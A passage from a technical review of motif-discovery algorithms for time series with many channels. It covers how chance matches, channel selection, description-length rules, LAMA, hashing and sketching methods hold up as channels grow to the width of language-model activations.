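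Neighbouring values in a real channel usually resemble each other, so a window of m steps holds fewer than m independent samples, and chance correlations are larger than in white noise. This problem is also known in brain imaging, where Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) warn in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* that autocorrelation biases the standard error of a correlation.

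*A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* gives a way to estimate the loss. The method computes the variance v of a chance correlation from each series' autocorrelation, which is its correlation with delayed copies of itself. The effective sample size is 1 + 1/v. If neighbouring values correlate at 0.9 and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with every further step, a window of 100 steps is worth about 12 independent samples. Using 12 in place of m raises the requirement for a ten-channel motif from 0.40 to about 0.87, which cancels the benefit of the longer window.

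A random walk is an extreme case. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) reports from earlier work that the variance of the correlation between two long, independent random walks approaches 0.2405, a standard deviation of 0.49. By the same formula, a long window is equivalent to only about five independent samples, and making it longer does not help.

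Zhu and Xie's simulations show the same pattern for distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Across 2,000 pairs of walks at each length, its mean stayed near 0.50 whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. For the increments of the same walks, the mean fell from 0.24 at 50 steps to 0.03 at 5,000. An analyst could therefore search the changes from one step to the next instead of the values. This removes the problem for a pure random walk but also changes which shapes count as similar.

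Correlated channels cause a separate problem. Suppose all 4,096 channels share a weak signal that accounts for a tenth of the variance in each, giving every pair of channels a correlation of 0.1. A chance repeat in the shared signal then appears in every channel. With windows of 20 steps, the best chance repeat in a single signal of 10,000 steps has a correlation of about 0.91. It adds 4,096 × 0.1 × 0.91, or about 373, to the total. A motif that needed 95 channels without the shared signal would need more than 400 with it.

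Duplicate channels make selection less effective because mSTAMP counts each one as separate evidence. If the 4,096 channels formed about 410 groups of ten identical channels, the requirement for a ten-channel motif at m = 20 would rise from 0.76 to about 0.95, almost as high as for a motif in one channel.

### A check against the random walks

The 2017 recording allows a small test of these estimates. tsmp's *Original data used in the mSTAMP demo* gives its length as 550 steps, which makes about 136,000 pairs of 30-step windows. STUMPY measured distances of 1.1 and 1.0 between the planted occurrences in their two channels. Both distances correspond to a correlation of about 0.98, so the motif's correlations sum to about 1.96.

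According to the white-noise formula, chance matches reach that total at about five channels. The motif should therefore survive one or two added random walks and disappear with eight, which matches what the paper's text reports. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula ignores both mSTAMP's use of plain distances, which helps the motif, and the smoothness of random walks, which helps chance matches.

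A fairer test compares distances and treats each window as 5.2 independent samples. It also needs a smaller number of pairs, because windows of a random walk that start a few steps apart are nearly identical. The closest pair in the first decoy channel was 1.1 apart, about the distance expected for the closest of 4,000 independent pairs. The estimates below use 4,000 pairs.

| Search | Planted motif | Best chance pair |
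|---|---|---|
| All three channels (one walk added) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| All ten channels (eight walks added) | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| Best one of ten channels | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Best two of ten channels | about 1.1 | 1.7 |

With one added walk, the motif and the best chance pair match almost equally well, which would explain why the paper's text reports success but its plot shows a failure. With eight walks, the chance pair is clearly the better match, consistent with the 100 trials.

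The last two rows also match what happened when STUMPY extended the recording to ten channels, eight of them decoys. The best one-channel match fell in a decoy, while the best two-channel match fell in the two correct channels. A single random walk often contains two stretches that look almost identical, but two walks seldom have such stretches at the same times. STUMPY's automatic rule chose k = 1 and so returned the match in the decoy.

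The same method applies to the experiment with 256 irrelevant channels, although the paper does not state the length of that recording or of its windows. If they were similar to those of the first recording, the four-channel motif needed an average correlation of about 0.96. Copies as exact as those in the first recording would reach that level, but copies with r = 0.9 would not. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore good evidence that selection can cope with hundreds of irrelevant channels when the occurrences are almost identical, but it is little evidence of how well selection works on looser repeats.

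This test is weak because it covers only a handful of results, one of which was used to set the number of pairs. It still supports the main pattern that a few smooth channels are enough to hide a motif from an all-channel search.

### Sparse and dense signals

Statisticians have studied a similar trade-off in change-point detection, where the task is to decide whether the means of d parallel series shift at some unknown time, when at most s of them shift. Liu, Gao and Samworth (2019), in *Minimax rates in sparse, high-dimensional changepoint detection*, worked out how strong a shift must be before any test can detect it reliably in independent Gaussian noise. They measure strength as the sum of the squared shifts across the series, multiplied by an effective number of observations.

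The formula for the required strength changes when s is about √(d ln ln(8n)), which is about 100 for 4,096 series and 10,000 steps. Above that boundary, in the dense case, the required strength is proportional to √(d ln ln(8n)) and doesn't depend on s. Below it, in the sparse case, the required strength is proportional to the larger of s·ln(e·d·ln ln(8n)/s²) and ln ln(8n).

For the same d and n, these expressions come to about 10 for a shift in one series, 56 for a shift in ten, and 100 for a shift in 100 or more series. The theory leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between these values are meaningful. A shift confined to ten series needs a little over half the total strength of a dense one, but each of the ten has to change far more than any series in a dense shift.

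The tests that achieve these limits resemble the two kinds of motif search. In the dense case, Liu and colleagues add up the squared shifts of all the series. In the sparse case, they first select series by discarding those whose shift falls below a threshold. Their boundary of 100 is close to the 120 to 160 channels at which selection stopped helping in the white-noise calculation.

The match is only approximate because the problems differ. A change-point test looks for a shift in level at one time, so the number of possible times enters only through ln ln(8n), which is 2.4 here. Motif search compares the shapes of all pairs of windows, so the corresponding term is ln N, which is 17.7. √d plays the same role in both problems because random contributions from d independent channels add up in proportion to √d.

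Later work on change-points often uses √d itself as the dividing line between sparse and dense changes. *High-dimensional sparsity-adaptive multiple change-point detection* (2026) calls a change sparse when it affects far fewer than √d series, moderate near √d, and dense far above it. In its simulations, the number of affected series is a tenth of √d, √d, or 70% of d, which for 4,096 channels would be about 6, 64 and 2,867. A ten-channel motif in a residual stream of that width would be well inside the sparse range.

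The benefit of sparsity depends on the noise. Liu and colleagues found that when every pair of series has the same positive covariance, this covariance can make a change harder or easier to detect, depending on how sparse the change is. A sparse change can become easier to detect because a test can estimate the shared noise from the many unaffected series and subtract it. mSTAMP doesn't make this correction, but an analyst could remove a common signal before the search.

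Extreme values can remove the advantage of selection. *Robust mean change point testing in high-dimensional data with heavy tails* (2023) shows that with extremely heavy-tailed noise, in which very large values are fairly common, there is no sparse regime, and knowing that a change is sparse does not make it easier to detect. Motif search has a similar weakness when a single spike dominates each of two windows. If the spikes fall at the same position, the correlation between the windows is close to 1 whatever the other values are. With windows of 20 steps, two randomly placed spikes line up about one time in twenty.

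An unknown s is less of a problem in change-point detection. Liu and colleagues constructed a test that tries s = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the boundary, and then all d series together. For 4,096 series and 10,000 steps, that makes eight settings. A change needs to be at most a constant factor stronger for this test to detect it than for a test given the true s. This works because each setting has its own threshold, based on what chance alone would produce. mSTAMP provides no such thresholds for its different values of k.

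## How is the number of channels in a motif decided?

Distance alone isn't enough to choose k, because the average distance over a pair's k best-matching channels never falls as k grows. Any rule for choosing k must therefore allow some increase in distance to include more channels.

### The elbow rule

The elbow rule is to plot the lowest value of P_k against k and choose the last k before a sharp rise. As long as k is no larger than s, the number of channels that contain the motif, each added channel also contains it and the average distance rises slowly. At k = s + 1, mSTAMP has to include an irrelevant channel, so the average rises sharply. Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this with six random walks, two of which contain a planted motif. The curve is nearly flat up to k = 2 and jumps at k = 3.

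The jump in average distance when a channel is added depends on how many channels came before it. If the first k channels have an average distance A and the next one has distance D, the average rises by (D − A)/(k + 1). An irrelevant channel has a weight of one third in the average when it joins a two-channel motif, but only one eleventh when it joins a ten-channel one. Plotting the motif pair's sorted distances instead of their running average avoids this dilution.

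STUMPY's tutorial says that the elbow method "isn't robust and cannot be easily automated". Its example has only three channels.

### The elbow among thousands of channels

With thousands of channels, the best-matching irrelevant channel may match almost as well as the worst-matching channel that belongs to the motif. For a pair of windows that the search has already found, the best chance match among 4,096 independent channels of white noise has a correlation of about 0.7 if the windows are 20 steps long and about 0.34 if they are 100 steps long.

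The table shows the calculated effect of this on the curve for a ten-channel motif. The calculation assumes that the occurrences correlate at r = 0.9 in each motif channel, apart from the sampling error expected in a window of that length.

| k | Average distance, m = 20 | Increase | Average distance, m = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.95 | 0.07 | 4.41 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2.04 | 0.09 | 4.49 | 0.08 |
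| 11 | 2.17 | 0.13 | 5.12 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 2.28 | 0.12 | 5.66 | 0.54 |

With 100-step windows, the increase at the eleventh channel is eight times the previous increase. With 20-step windows, it is only about one and a half times as large, which is too small to spot on a plot. Looser repeats have no elbow. At r = 0.8 and m = 20, the weakest of the ten true channels would typically have a measured correlation of about 0.62, and about seven irrelevant channels would match better. Smooth channels should have the same effect as short windows.

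The step reappears if the analyst compares each candidate with the best match expected by chance for the same k. For m = 20 and 10,000 steps of white noise, the estimated correlations of the best chance pair were 0.96, 0.86, 0.76, 0.69 and 0.62 for k = 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The motif in the table would average about 0.95, 0.94, 0.89, 0.71 and 0.56. This is slightly below chance at k = 1, above it by 0.08 at k = 3, and above it by only 0.02 at k = 30. The difference is largest, at 0.13, when k = 10, which is the true number of channels. This version of the rule is only a calculation so far, and using it on real data would require a chance curve that reflects how smooth and how correlated the channels are.

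### The description-length rule

Yeh and colleagues' automatic rule treats the choice of k as a compression problem. If two windows are nearly the same, a program can store one of them in full and record only how the other differs. The rule chooses the k that gives the smallest total size.

The 2017 paper's toy case has two series of ten whole numbers, each number taking 4 bits:

- 1, 2, 0, 12, 4, 5, 2, 1, 10, 15
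- 1, 2, 0, 11, 4, 5, 1, 0, 10, 15

The two series take 80 bits when stored separately. Every difference between them is 0 or 1, so ten bits are enough to turn the second series into the first. Storing the second series and the differences takes 40 + 10 = 50 bits.

Yeh's published code shows how the rule works on real windows. It rescales each window, rounds every value to one of 2^b levels, and picks the k channels in which the two rounded windows differ least. It then counts v, the number of distinct values among all the differences in those channels. The total size in bits is

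b(2dm − km) + km·log₂ v + b·v.

The first term counts the bits for the windows that the program stores in full, which are both windows in each unchosen channel and one window in each of the k chosen channels. The second term counts the bits for the km differences, and the third counts the bits for a list of the values those differences can take. This formula gives 58 bits for the toy case because it includes the list's two 4-bit entries, which the paper's count leaves out.

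Suppose there are six channels, two of which carry the motif, with b = 4 and m = 30. Uncompressed, the two windows take 1,440 bits. If the differences in the motif channels take only three values, the size falls to about 1,380 bits for k = 1 and 1,307 for k = 2. Adding an irrelevant third channel might raise v, the number of distinct differences, to 18, which would increase the size to 1,527 bits. The increase is large because v is counted across all the chosen channels, so one irrelevant channel makes the differences in the motif channels take more bits too.

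The same feature biases the rule against motifs with many channels. Once v reaches 2^b, a difference takes as many bits as an ordinary value, so storing differences saves nothing. A motif in 100 channels with r = 0.9 and m = 20 has 2,000 differences, and with b = 4 a few unusually large ones would be enough to bring v close to 16. The rule would then tend to select a smaller subset of the motif's channels.

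The number of levels also matters. Yeh's demonstration uses b = 4, but STUMPY uses b = 8 (256 levels) by default. At 256 levels, a single channel with 30-step windows saves space only if its differences take at most 15 distinct values. Even two windows with a correlation of 0.98 would typically produce about 20 if the differences between them are random noise. The rule can still return the k with the smallest total, but that may just be the k that expands the data least. Yeh's code stops when the best total is larger than the uncompressed size, but STUMPY's function has no such check. In the small example in STUMPY's documentation, the raw data take 96 bits, and the function returns 80 bits for one channel and 111.5 for two.

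### How well the description-length rule works

The rule did very well in the 2017 test with a planted four-channel motif and up to 256 random walks. Yeh and colleagues also applied it repeatedly to recordings of one person doing twelve activities while wearing a heart-rate monitor and motion sensors on the wrist, chest and ankle, removing each motif they found before searching the remaining profile. They mostly found motifs from active movements such as running before those from lying, sitting and standing. At the best stopping point, the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88.

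That score is less informative than it looks, because finding the best stopping point required the activity labels. In addition, nine of the twelve activities counted as active, so many of the retrieved motifs would have been active ones anyway. The test didn't measure whether the rule chose sensible channels.

STUMPY's tutorial provides a small test of the rule's stability because it adds seven new random walks to the three-channel example each time the documentation is rebuilt. In one build, the rule chose the decoy among the ten channels. In another, with the same code but different random walks, it returned the two correct channels. The surrounding text reports success in both cases. Comments in Yeh's demonstration warn that the rule's output is less stable when the user stops the search early, after 10% of the windows.

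On real recordings, Schäfer and Leser found that the description-length rule tends to select noisy or nearly constant channels. It picked two quiet stretches of the loudness channel that looked like straight lines in a suite from *The Lord of the Rings*, and the fade-out at the end of the Rolling Stones' "Paint It Black". A steady fade is close to a straight line, and any two straight lines that slope the same way match perfectly once rescaled. The differences between two such passages take few values, so those differences compress very well.

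Completely flat windows, such as those of an inactive neuron, are the extreme case. STUMPY sets them to zero before counting bits, so two flat windows have no differences and including the channel adds almost no bits.

In Yeh's code, the guided search function, where the user supplies the number of channels k, finds the positions of the motif with z-normalised distance but then ranks the channels by their raw differences. A channel can therefore rank as the best match just because its values are small. If the channels have different scales, ranking them again by z-normalised distance avoids this problem.

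### From pairs to sets

Everything so far concerns a pair motif. If a pattern occurs ten times, the analyst usually wants all ten occurrences and one list of channels that applies to them all. Choosing the best channels separately for each pair can produce a different list for each pair.

Suppose the windows are 32 steps long, so that a distance of 2.5 means a correlation of 0.9 and a distance of 8 means no correlation. Three windows A, B and C have these distances in three channels:

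| Pair | Arm | Left foot | Right foot | Best single channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| B and C | 8 | 8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 2.5 |

If each pair may use its own best channel, no two windows are more than 2.5 apart, so the three look like an excellent motif set even though no channel repeats in all of them. If the whole set must use one channel, the largest distance is 8 whichever channel is chosen. Three other windows that are 3.5 apart in the arm channel would rank below A, B and C under the first criterion and well above them under the second. The same problem arises in a real case, Schäfer and Leser's boxing example, in which some stretches share a punch and others only footsteps.

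The false set needs several different channels. If the left foot matched in two of the pairs, the triangle inequality would limit its distance in the third to 5. A recording with few channels can therefore contain only a limited number of such sets, but a language model's residual stream has enough channels for many. In white noise with 4,096 channels, any two 20-step windows correlate at about 0.7 on their best channel. If each pair can use its own best channel, a group of windows of any size would look like a one-channel motif set with correlations around 0.7. If the whole group had to share one channel, three random windows would reach only about 0.4, and larger groups less.

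STUMPY builds a motif set from the best pair of windows. It chooses the channels using that pair, with description length deciding how many if the user hasn't supplied k, and then looks for other windows that are close to the first one on those channels. By default it returns at most nine further windows. All the occurrences are therefore compared on the same channels, but those channels depend entirely on the first pair, so if that pair matched by coincidence, the whole set is spurious.

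### How LAMA chooses one set of channels

LAMA, Schäfer and Leser's algorithm, uses all of a motif's occurrences to choose the channels. The user specifies k, the number of channels. For a motif with q occurrences, LAMA looks for the q windows and k channels that minimise the extent, which is the largest distance between any two of the windows when every pair is compared on the same k channels.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so LAMA takes each window in turn and builds one candidate set around it:

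1. In each channel, find the window's q − 1 nearest neighbours that don't overlap it or one another.
2. Rank the channels by the distance to the farthest of these neighbours, and keep the first k.
3. Take the neighbours found in the top-ranked channel as the other members of the set.
4. Compute the extent of the set on the k chosen channels.

LAMA selects the candidate with the smallest extent. It skips the last step for a candidate when the distance to the farthest neighbour already exceeds the smallest extent found so far.

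LAMA can select different channels for different motifs in the same recording. Schäfer and Leser reduced the song "Paint It Black" to seven channels describing its sound spectrum. LAMA found half of a repeated verse in channels 0, 1 and 2, and a motif that overlaps the humming near the end in channels 0, 1 and 5.

The ranking in step 2 has the same weakness as post-sorting, because an irrelevant channel ranks highly if it has close matches anywhere in the recording. With 4,096 white-noise channels, 10,000 steps, 20-step windows, r = 0.8 and q = 2, about 440 irrelevant channels would rank ahead of a typical motif channel. They would fill most of the k places, so the true motif would score badly in step 4.

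Larger sets mostly remove the problem, because an irrelevant channel must then have several close matches for the same window. The estimate falls to about 25 channels for q = 3 and one for q = 4. LAMA should therefore work much better for a pattern that occurs many times than for one that occurs twice, at least if the channels behave like white noise.

LAMA can estimate q and the window length from the data. It chooses q by looking for an elbow in the extent as the set grows, which correctly gave four occurrences of the Hobbits' theme in the *Lord of the Rings* suite. LAMA also improves the choice of which channels to use, but it has no corresponding method for k, so the user still has to decide how many.

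### The LAMA benchmark

Schäfer and Leser tested the algorithm on 14 recordings with 5 to 93 channels and 506 to 11,693 time steps. Four are motion captures, seven are songs or film music, and the others are a starling's song, cryptocurrency prices and physiotherapy exercises. The two marked the motif occurrences by hand, 3 to 20 per recording. They counted a reported window as correct if it overlapped a marked occurrence by at least half. Precision is the share of reported windows that were correct, and recall is the share of marked occurrences that the method found.

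| Method | Channels used | Returns | Mean precision (%) | Mean recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | k chosen for the set | Set | 88.7 | 95.1 |
| K-Motifs, all channels | All | Set | 76.8 | 82.6 |
| K-Motifs, first channels | The first k in the file | Set | 61.1 | 70.8 |
| mSTAMP | k chosen for the pair | Pair | 53.9 | 36.7 |
| mSTAMP with description length | Chosen by the rule | Pair | 46.2 | 29.0 |

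K-Motifs is an older method that collects all windows within a fixed distance of a central one. Schäfer and Leser gave each method whichever of the true window length, number of occurrences and number of channels it could use. The scores therefore show how well LAMA works when k is already known, which is rare for a new kind of data. LAMA did worst on "Under Pressure" and "Ice Ice Baby", which share a famous bass line.

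The recall scores are unfair to mSTAMP because it returns only two windows. Given the number of occurrences listed for each of the 14 recordings, even a perfect pair would give a mean recall of only 35%. The reported 36.7% is slightly above that limit, although only about half of mSTAMP's windows were correct, so the recall calculation seems to differ from the paper's description of it. Precision is the better comparison. The benchmark also didn't include STUMPY's method for extending a pair to a set, which would have been a closer competitor.

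mSTAMP's mean precision was only 7.7 percentage points higher with the true k than with description length, although the medians were 100% and 0%. Over 14 recordings, that is about the difference made if one recording goes from two correct windows to none. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the description-length rule does worse than a known k. It is stronger evidence that knowing k isn't enough, since mSTAMP failed on nearly half of the recordings even with the true k. The closest pair in a real recording is often something trivial, such as two fade-outs.

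Searching for a set of windows rather than a pair probably helps to avoid such matches, because ten similar windows are much less likely to arise by chance than two. This makes it hard to tell how much of LAMA's lead over mSTAMP comes from its choice of channels. The comparison with all-channel K-Motifs is more useful because both methods return sets. LAMA leads K-Motifs by about 12 points in both precision and recall, though the two methods also define a set differently.

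### Is searching every channel meaningless?

Yeh and colleagues wrote that a search over all channels is "almost guaranteed to produce meaningless results", even when some of the channels contain a clear motif. This does not always hold. In the benchmark, the all-channel version of K-Motifs came second to LAMA and ahead of mSTAMP, even though mSTAMP was given the true number of channels, k. It also did much better than K-Motifs run on only the first k channels, so using too many channels did less harm than using an arbitrary few.

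Both results are consistent with the white-noise calculation if the benchmark's motifs occupy a large share of the channels. Schäfer and Leser chose recordings whose motifs people can easily recognise, such as refrains and whole movements, and a refrain changes most of the sound spectrum. Yeh and colleagues' all-channel search found the chorus of a pop song for the same reason. It failed in their tests on a boxing recording and on two-channel motifs among random walks.

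An all-channel search is therefore a sensible baseline for a table of activations, and it avoids choosing k. The benchmark can't show whether patterns in a language model span enough channels for this search to find them, because its recordings have at most 93 channels.

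## Which other algorithms select channels, and how many channels can they handle?

mSTAMP measures every pair of windows in every channel. Most of the alternatives run a cheap test first and measure only the pairs that pass it. Their authors designed them mainly for long recordings with at most a few dozen channels. A test that rejects nearly every unrelated pair at that width may reject almost none with 4,096 channels.

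### Turning windows into words

Minnen and colleagues published an early method of this kind in 2007. It replaces each window with a short string of letters and looks for strings that recur:

1. In each channel, rescale the window, cut it into equal segments, and average each segment.
2. Replace each average with a letter. The boundaries between letters lie where normally distributed values would use every letter equally often. The resulting string is the window's word.
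3. Pick a few letter positions at random and find all the words that agree on them. For each pair of windows, add one to a running count for every channel in which their words agree. Repeat with other positions.
4. Take the pairs with the highest counts, measure their actual distances, and use the 80% rule described earlier to decide which channels are relevant.

Comparing only some positions lets two words match even if a few letters differ. A program can find matches by sorting the words into buckets instead of comparing every pair, so the running time grows linearly with n as long as few words agree by chance.

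Earlier versions of the method counted a pair only if its words agreed in all channels. Minnen and colleagues count each channel separately, which lets them detect a motif in only two channels but also adds counts for chance agreements. With four letters and four positions, two unrelated words agree about one time in 256, so an unrelated pair in a six-channel recording rarely gets a count. With 4,096 channels, every pair would get about 16 counts per round, give or take four. The ten extra counts from a ten-channel motif would not stand out among 50 million such pairs.

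The table of counts would also fill up, and the running time would no longer be linear. The program uses a larger alphabet when the table gets crowded, but this also makes true matches harder to find.

Ceccarello and colleagues ran into this problem when they reimplemented the method for comparison. On a song split into 32 frequency bands, with 14,859 time steps, their implementation took 2.3 hours, while an exact search took 84 seconds. The program kept discarding tables that were too dense and starting again. On some recordings, the distances of the motifs it returned were off by as much as 40%. The original authors might have tuned the method better, but its design causes the problem with dense tables.

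### Motifs of unknown length

*Discovering Subdimensional Motifs of Different Lengths in Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (Gao and Lin, 2019) presents CHIME, an algorithm that uses the same kind of words but needs only a minimum window length, not a fixed one. CHIME joins neighbouring short windows in one channel into a longer one and checks whether the longer window's word has already occurred in that channel at a similar length. If it has, CHIME extends both windows until their words differ. It then compares the words at the same two places in every other channel and adds the channels where they match.

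This order matters. CHIME compares all channels at the same two places, so it avoids the post-sorting error of combining matches from different times.

In eight channels of household electricity data, CHIME found a 2,000-step motif, in which someone switched on a computer and then a television, and a 300-step motif involving a kettle and a toaster. A search with a single window length would probably have missed one of them.

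Gao and Lin also planted motifs in twenty random walks of a million steps. Each motif occupied 3 to 15 channels and had ten occurrences with 5% noise, so the copies were nearly identical, as in most planted tests. They scored each result by its overlap with the planted motif in both time and channels. The median score was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

CHIME's speed advantage over mSTAMP shrinks as channels are added. The table compares the two on random walks of 160,000 steps, with mSTAMP searching for a single window length.

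| Channels | CHIME | mSTAMP, one length | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 min | 1.72 h | 94 |
| 50 | 3.4 min | 3.45 h | 61 |
| 100 | 10.5 min | 6.9 h | 39 |
| 200 | 33.5 min | 13.8 h | 25 |

Doubling the number of channels roughly triples CHIME's running time but only doubles mSTAMP's. If both trends continued to 4,096 channels, CHIME would take about three days and mSTAMP about twelve days.

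Accuracy is a bigger concern for activations. Words work well for long, smooth patterns because averaging each segment removes noise. Gao and Lin mostly used a minimum length of 300 steps and five-letter words from a six-letter alphabet. In a 20-token window, each letter would cover only four tokens, so averaging would remove less noise.

A rough calculation for white noise suggests that two occurrences with r = 0.9 would then share a word in only about one motif channel in ten, and unrelated windows in about one channel in 1,100. For a ten-channel motif among 4,096 channels, CHIME would therefore find about one of the motif's channels and four irrelevant ones.

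### Hashing each channel

MOMENTI, the algorithm by Ceccarello and colleagues, uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts items into buckets so that similar items tend to share one. To hash a rescaled window x, the program multiplies its m values by m random numbers a, adds up the products, adds a random offset b, divides by a bucket width w, and rounds down:

h(x) = ⌊(a · x + b) / w⌋.

The sums of two windows a distance D apart differ by a random amount with standard deviation D, so close windows usually land in the same bucket. For 20-step windows and a bucket width of w = 8, the paper's formula gives two windows a 0.80 probability of sharing a bucket if their correlation is r = 0.9, and 0.45 if r = 0.

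A single hash separates close pairs from distant ones poorly, so MOMENTI requires eight hashes to agree. This lowers the probability of a match to 0.17 for close pairs and 0.0016 for distant ones. MOMENTI repeats this with up to 200 sets of hashes to give close pairs many chances to match.

MOMENTI hashes each channel separately. In every repetition, it looks for pairs of windows whose strings agree in at least k channels, measures their exact k-channel distance, and remembers the closest pair so far. It then works out how likely it is to have missed a closer one. Let p be the probability that a single hash agrees in all k channels at once, if every channel were as far apart as the worst of the k channels in the best pair. After j repetitions with strings of i hashes, the probability of having missed a closer pair is at most

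(1 − p^i)^j.

The search stops when this falls below δ, a failure probability that the user chooses (0.01 by default), so the answer is the same as mSTAMP's with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If 200 repetitions are not enough, MOMENTI drops the last hash from each string, which makes agreement easier, and goes through the repetitions again. In the worst case, it compares all pairs.

The savings are large on long recordings with few channels. Ceccarello and colleagues compared MOMENTI with STUMPY's version of mSTAMP on an eight-core machine:

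| Recording | n | d | k | MOMENTI | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaporator | 7,000 | 5 | 2 | 0.55 s | 4.45 s |
| Song | 14,859 | 32 | 4 | 8.1 s | 84 s |
| Weather | 100,057 | 8 | 2 | 33 s | 1,036 s |

The exact search returns results for every k, while these MOMENTI runs covered only a single value. MOMENTI took 48 seconds to search all values from 2 to 8 on the weather data, which is still about 22 times faster than the exact search.

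The paper only estimates how long the exact search would take on longer recordings, and the estimates look too low. They rise from 2.7 days for 450,000 steps of whale song to 7.2 days for 6.4 million steps of earthquake data. Both recordings have 32 channels, so a quadratic algorithm should take about 200 times as long on the second.

The real recordings have at most 32 channels. MOMENTI also achieved a recall of 1 with up to 256 random walks added as channels, which extends the evidence to 288 channels. The paper gives no running times for that test, and they matter because the agreement rule should stop saving work as channels are added.

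With the probabilities above, two unrelated windows agree on all eight hashes in an average of 0.05 channels when there are 32 channels, and in 6.5 when there are 4,096. With 4,096 channels and k = 10, about 12% of unrelated pairs would pass in a single repetition, and nearly all would pass at least once in 200 repetitions. MOMENTI would then measure almost every pair, as mSTAMP does.

Longer strings would screen out more unrelated pairs, but also the motif. Even with eight hashes, the chance that all ten motif channels agree in the same repetition is about two in a hundred million.

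The paper proves that the expected number of distance calculations grows more slowly than n², but the proof counts only agreements on a pair's best k channels. It omits the other sets of k channels that might agree by chance, which account for most agreements when there are thousands of channels.

### Adding channels together

*Sketching Multidimensional Time Series for Fast Discord Mining* (Yeh, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to save time, which is to merge channels before searching for discords. The method, called a count sketch, randomly assigns each of the d channels to one of about √d groups, multiplies each channel by +1 or −1 at random, and adds up the channels in each group. With 10,000 channels, this gives about 100 sums of about 100 channels each.

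The program computes an ordinary matrix profile for each group's summed channels and takes the highest value as the discord. It then checks each channel in that group, only at the time of the discord, to find the one responsible. The running time of the slow part grows with √d instead of d, where d is the number of channels.

Sums can preserve a discord because a large difference in one channel is hard to cancel. Take two windows i and j, and let D_c be their distance in channel c. Averaged over the random signs, the squared distance between the summed windows is

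D₁² + D₂² + … + D_q²

for a group of q channels, before the sum is rescaled. No term is negative. One large term is therefore enough to make the total large, but the total is small only if every term is small. A discord needs the first condition and a match needs the second.

For a group of ten channels and windows 100 steps long, the correlation between two summed windows is, on average, the mean of the correlations in the ten channels.

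| Case | One channel | Other nine | Sum | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary window in a repeating recording | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| Discord in one channel | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 6.2 |
| Match in one channel | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 13.5 |
| Unrelated windows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The discord stands out from ordinary windows, but the match is barely closer than an unrelated pair. In 10,000 steps of white noise, the closest chance pair in a single sum would be only about 9.5 apart, so the search would never return the match.

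Merging 4,096 channels this way would make 64 groups of 64. A ten-channel motif would be scattered across the groups, and a group containing one of its channels would have an average correlation of about 0.014. Ceccarello and colleagues describe the same weakness in an older motif method that uses principal component analysis to compress all channels into one series. A few noise channels are enough to leave that series with little useful information.

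The discord in the table is still detectable because the other nine channels repeat themselves. If those channels were noise, an unusual window in one channel would hardly change the sum. Yeh and colleagues make a similar assumption in their stronger proof, which requires the channels to share a cycle, such as a daily or weekly one.

They also prove a guarantee without this assumption, but it applies only to discords with a distance above m·d^(1/4)/√δ, where δ is again the failure probability. For 10,000 channels and 100-step windows, that threshold is more than 1,000, while the largest possible z-normalised distance is 20. The guarantee therefore has no practical use, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

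The main experiment used between 250 and 10,000 channels, each a random walk of 10,000 steps, with 100 trials for each number of channels. At 10,000 channels, the sketch was 50 times faster than the exact search and succeeded almost every time. A trial counted as a success if the returned window ranked in the top 0.01% by discord score. With 10,000 channels, about 9,900 windows meet that standard, so the sketch often finds a strong discord but not necessarily the strongest.

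The gains on real data were smaller because the recordings had fewer channels. The sketch was 3.6 times faster on data from 108 metro stations in Taipei and 13 times faster on hourly payments in about 1,000 merchant categories. Two nearby rock concerts caused the top discord in the metro data, a weekend surge at a station that normally serves office workers.

On two water systems with labelled attacks, the sketch had an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 on the first system and 0.72 on the second, while the exact search had 0.83 and 0.62. Adding 200 random walks to each system lowered the sketch's score on the second system to 0.64 and left the other three scores unchanged.

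### Accuracy as channels increase

The clearest measurements of how a multichannel matrix profile performs with more channels also come from anomaly detection. In April 2026, Yeh tested a pre-sorting matrix profile on TSB-AD, a public benchmark that includes 180 multichannel recordings. The matrix profile's average VUS-PR, a score based on precision and recall, was 0.354, the highest of all the methods. A convolutional neural network (CNN) averaged 0.313 but had a better average rank (7.7 against 10.8), so the matrix profile's higher average came from much higher scores on some recordings.

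Those wins were mostly on recordings with few channels:

| Channels | Matrix profile's score minus the CNN's |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | +0.252 |
| 4–19 | +0.080 |
| 20–31 | −0.080 |
| 32–248 | −0.172 |

Yeh suggests that the matrix profile misses relations between channels, which the neural network can learn. He proposes whitening the data first, which removes correlations between channels and gives them equal variance. This might also help a motif search in which many channels duplicate one another. However, each whitened channel is a mixture of the original ones, so the analyst would have to work out which original channels a motif involves.

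The chosen settings may also explain the decline. Yeh picked them using 20 separate recordings, on which a cutoff at 70% of the channels gave the best average score. Because the distances are sorted from largest to smallest, this cutoff mainly detects anomalies that span at least 70% of the channels. In a recording with 100 channels, an anomaly in five of them would have little effect on the score. The decline may therefore reflect a poor choice of k for wide recordings as much as a limit of the method.

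The groups may also differ in other ways, such as recording length. The matrix profile beat the CNN by 0.219 on the longer half of the recordings and lost by 0.133 on the shorter half, and the report does not separate the effects of length and width. The trend is a reason to be cautious about wide data, but we can't use it to calculate an error rate for motifs.

### The widest motif searches

No published motif search appears to have been run on a recording with more than 1,000 channels. *MINT* (Kaka, Der and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a method that looks for groups of sensors whose readings repeat at the same times. One of its datasets has 8,303 usable traffic sensors in California, but each trial used a random sample of 100.

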